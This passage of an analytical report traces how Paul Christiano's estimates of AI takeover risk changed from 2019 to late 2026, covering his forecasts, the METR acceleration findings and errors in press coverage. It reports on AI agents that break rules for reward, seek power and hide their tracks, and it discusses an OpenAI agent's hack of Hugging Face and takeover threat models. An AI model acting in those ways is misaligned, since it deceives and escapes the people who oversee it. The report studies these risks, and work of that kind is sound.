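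If the differences were only noise, some of the later numbers would probably be lower than the earlier ones. A commenter on the 2021 survey thought it natural for estimates to fluctuate, but saw a strong trend in one direction as a sign of bias. The commenter had noticed that they gave lower probabilities of advanced AI than usual when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. Christiano may similarly have found it easier to state high numbers in 2023 than in 2019, though there is no direct evidence that he did. He gave his expected loss from failed alignment only twice, as 10% and then as 10% to 20%, and two answers are too few to distinguish a trend from noise.

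The similarity of those two answers isn't strong evidence that his view stayed the same either. Christiano said in 2019 that he sometimes anchored on things he had said before, and joked that if someone told him he had once said 85%, he might answer that it was really 82%. A reader of the 2023 post suggested treating each day's number as a random draw and publishing the average or the usual range. A range for each year would make it easier to tell whether his view had changed.

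Christiano put more weight on some of his 2023 numbers than on others. He wrote that only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build was really related to his day job, and that on the other questions he was just a person who had thought about them a bit in passing. He didn't recommend deferring even to the 15%, and definitely not to the rest. The estimate he knew most about is the closest to his 2019 figure, and most of the apparent jump to 46% comes from questions he had considered much less.

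## The reasons Christiano gave and what later moved him

In the 2019 interview, Bergal asked Christiano what evidence would significantly change his estimate, and he gave a fairly specific answer, according to the AI Impacts transcript. Readers can use his answer to check whether that evidence had arrived by April 2023, when he gave his higher numbers, or by September 2026, when he announced a change of view.

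### What he was waiting for in 2019

Christiano expected much of the evidence to come from more powerful AI systems. He wanted to know whether an AI would behave well to win people's trust and then betray them. If one did so "despite modest effort to prevent it", he would accept that the inner alignment problem really happens. He also wanted to see how models generalise to situations unlike their training, and how often they do something crazy there.

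Another open question was how well simple oversight works. An AI may learn things its overseers don't know and exploit that knowledge as it optimises, producing results that are actually bad. Christiano thought that more capable systems would show how often this happens.

He also said he knew little about the institutions that would have to handle the problem, and could learn more by watching how well they solved similar ones. Further theoretical work would show whether a solution on paper was likely. Bad news on any of these points would weaken one of his "saving throws", the separate ways things could still turn out well.

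Fernandez asked how much it would matter if "prosaic" AI, built by extending existing techniques, turned out to be impossible to align. Christiano said it depended on what people had found out. Learning that no method worked perfectly at every level of capability wasn't necessarily damning, because developers might still succeed almost all the time. Learning that no method would work and that building such an AI would definitely kill everyone sounded "pretty bad", but people might still decide not to build it. So even very bad technical news would not have settled the matter for him without evidence about how people would respond.

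### What he still did not know in 2023

In his April 2023 post, Christiano didn't present his estimates as having risen or give reasons for a rise. He explained more of the reasoning behind his numbers in his replies to readers. He had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be. He didn't know whether AIs would hide their aims from their trainers, whether models that learn to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, or how much intellectual work AI systems would be doing before they were able to take over. He had little sympathy for people who were confident either way about whether the problem was real and hard to fix.

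The first two of these questions are close to the ones he raised in 2019. If he still considered them open, their answers can't have raised his estimate. His uncertainty also explains why he could give a 22% chance of takeover without a strong argument that takeover was likely, since someone who doesn't know whether a problem exists, or how hard it is, won't usually give a probability near zero.

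### Shorter timelines as a cause

When a reader of the post asked how much the estimates depended on timelines and on progress in alignment research, Christiano addressed only the research. The case that shorter timelines raised his estimates therefore rests on his 2019 remark about AI coming soon and on his forecasts. His estimated chance of advanced AI by about 2040 seems to have risen from 25% in December 2021 to 40% in October 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him.

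Even under assumptions that favour it, this explanation has a limited effect. Suppose AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives before about 2040 and harmless if it arrives later. The higher chance of early arrival then multiplies the total risk by 1.6, raising it from 10% to 16%. The increase could be larger only if the danger were concentrated in AI that arrives by about 2030. But in 2021 he gave arrival by then a chance of only 5% to 10%, so nearly every such arrival would have to end in disaster for the total risk to have been 10%.

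The timing also raises a doubt about this explanation. The interview with Patel took place six months after the April post, so some of the shift in his timelines may have come after he published the numbers it is supposed to explain.

### The change he announced in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a footnote he put the all-things-considered risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but added that he had no model that produced precise or stable estimates. This time he gave reasons, which he summarised as the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment.

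His first reason was that AI may soon do AI research by itself. OpenAI had predicted that within 18 months it might have systems capable of fully automating this research. Christiano's own forecast ranged from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, better systems are also better researchers, which can then improve the systems further. He thought this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence, and he expected people to lose control of it permanently unless alignment became more robust first.

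His second reason was that developers train AI agents to maximize reward. In theory, an agent trained this way might undermine human control, seek power and cover its tracks to pursue goals that merely correlate with reward. Christiano wrote that public evidence from recent incidents suggested this was more than theoretical. He did not name the incidents in the statement, but according to Gibbs, he later discussed OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in a public lecture.

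This is close to the evidence he had asked for in 2019, but he had imagined an AI that patiently behaves well until it can betray people. An agent that breaks rules for reward and hides it need not have a long-term plan, so its behaviour is better evidence of weak oversight than of patient deception. Such behaviour would still count against the hope that developers can get what they want by fixing problems as they appear.

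Christiano also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In November he added that companies' risk assessment and governance were probably too immature for them to notice when things began to go wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano also said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work.

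### The estimates of November 2026

On 5 November METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

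Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what would happen if the acceleration continued smoothly. A year's worth of progress had brought AI from a modest effect on research to doubling its speed. At double speed, the next year's worth takes six months and doubles the speed again, the one after that takes three months, and the next takes six weeks. The sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... approaches 12 months, so by this calculation progress becomes infinite within a year. Cotra called the calculation naive and expected software to reach a limit eventually, but thought that limit was very far away.

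Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto the following week, in a series organised by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. He began the first by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. If developers build AI as fast as possible, he said, a takeover in that period is "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would intervene to reduce the risk, but thought it would remain "exceptionally high" even then. He thought much of the risk would come later, but also saw a meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months.

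In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November, Christiano roughly estimated the risk of takeover in the coming year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that significantly slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow.

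Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude. In terms of ratios, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, so his September figure of 4% was already more like 10% than 1%. The phrase alone therefore doesn't show that his estimate rose over the next two months, although Constantin's headline gave the new figure as "about 10%". His estimate may well have risen after the METR report, which Constantin lists among the things that changed his view, along with hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. But the METR report can't explain the change he had already announced in September.

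Commentators disagreed about how far such evidence should move anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought people were right to shift to shorter timelines but should have made much of that shift months earlier. He also worried that some were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, took the interview as a further reason to shorten his own timelines, but noted that Christiano had stressed how uncertain timelines were.

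### Errors in the reports of the lecture

Some news reports credited Christiano with a much more alarming number. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article, quoted him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that AI misalignment would stop people from living normally within a year. The article cited Gizmodo for his remarks at the lecture. But the Gizmodo report, *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026), attributed the 20 percent estimate to Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, and linked to Shlegeris's post on X. In the passages that Wells quotes from the lecture, Christiano gives no percentage for the coming year.

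Shlegeris's 20% also covers more than Christiano's 10%, which was only about takeover. Shlegeris included people who are dead or enslaved and anyone whose life is disrupted by collateral damage, such as the release of bioweapons or the start of a major war. The two men were closer on superintelligence itself. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Shlegeris as also giving it a one in three chance within a year.

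Wilkins also changed the timeframe for the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so" and didn't make clear that the odds apply only to the fastest path. Wells wrongly reported in a subtitle that Christiano said AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano said that an AI accident is the most likely reason that most people in the room will die. The most likely cause of death can still be unlikely. If AI had a 25% chance of killing someone and no other single cause had more than a 20% chance, AI would be the most likely cause, but that person would have a 75% chance of dying of something else.

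### Whether the timing or the danger changed

The change is clearest in the near-term risk. In 2023 Christiano put the overall chance of takeover at 22% and the chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2030 at 15%. If takeover were equally likely whenever AI arrived, these figures would imply about a 3% chance of takeover from AI arriving by 2030 (0.15 × 0.22). In September 2026 he gave a 15% chance of losing control by September 2029, about five times the figure implied by his 2023 estimates.

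His estimate of the danger if people make little effort to prevent it seems to have changed less than his expected timing. In 2023 he put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, with no deadline. The coin flip of 2026 is the same number, but it covers only three years and assumes that developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. The comparison is this report's own inference.

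The deadline matters because superintelligence might not arrive before it. If superintelligence had a 75% chance of arriving within three years on the fastest path, and takeover happened only if it arrived, a 50% chance of takeover would mean a two-thirds chance once it had arrived. The danger from a given system may have risen too. But a change from 50% to two-thirds is no larger than the variation Christiano had said to expect in his answers from day to day. His timelines changed far more, from a 15% chance by 2030 to a one in three chance within a year if nobody slows down.

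His figures for the coming year fit together reasonably well. A one in three chance of superintelligence multiplied by a one in two chance of takeover gives about 17%, which is consistent with "significantly more than" 10%. This calculation too is the report's own inference, and it combines numbers with different conditions. The one in three applies to one year on the current path without a slowdown, while the one in two applies to three years on the fastest path. The one in two also already allows for superintelligence not arriving, so the chance of takeover once it has arrived may be higher. But an AI that arrives late in the year might not take over until the next one.

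None of the 2026 figures is for takeover with no time limit, so they don't show directly whether the 22% has risen. Christiano's definition of takeover was also a little looser, because he no longer explicitly excluded AIs that share human values or care a lot about people. In the Toronto lecture he described AI systems that pursue goals and make the decisions, and that one person could no more stop than they could stop the US military.

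Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also thought that mainly the timing had changed. Otherwise, he wrote, Christiano described a world remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. This judgement is about how the danger arises rather than how likely it is, and it may understate a change in Christiano's view of how fast AI could advance. In April 2023 Christiano contrasted the gradual acceleration he expected with the extremely fast transformation Yudkowsky expected. By September 2026 he thought six months of automated research might produce superintelligence.

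His hopes for a solution also came to depend more on AI. In 2019 he had given researchers at least a one in three chance of solving alignment on paper in advance. According to Patel's summary of the 2026 interview, he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope, in that account, was that AIs would find the answer during the intelligence explosion. He had always expected later AIs to help align their successors, but now they might have only months to do it.

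### Criticism of his board seat

Wilkins argued that Christiano's actions undermined his position, and asked why researchers like him weren't spending every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls if they truly believed their company's products could wipe out humanity. Dellinger also thought it fair to expect more from a board member than warnings and promises of better oversight, and pointed out that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits, which can use urgency to raise money.

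Christiano said he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He hoped to bring expertise to the committee that oversees safety, and wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices. He also thought that developers could do a lot on their own, including slowing down and sharing evidence about risk, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would need international coordination.

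In the November interview, speaking as a private citizen, he went further and called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Otherwise, he argued, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. He thought fixing security would take at least some months and perhaps a year, and admitted that few people shared his view. Wilkins reasonably asks about how Christiano can best reduce the risk, but the answer has little bearing on whether his estimate of that risk is right. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10% could consistently decide either to stay out of OpenAI or to try to change it from the inside.
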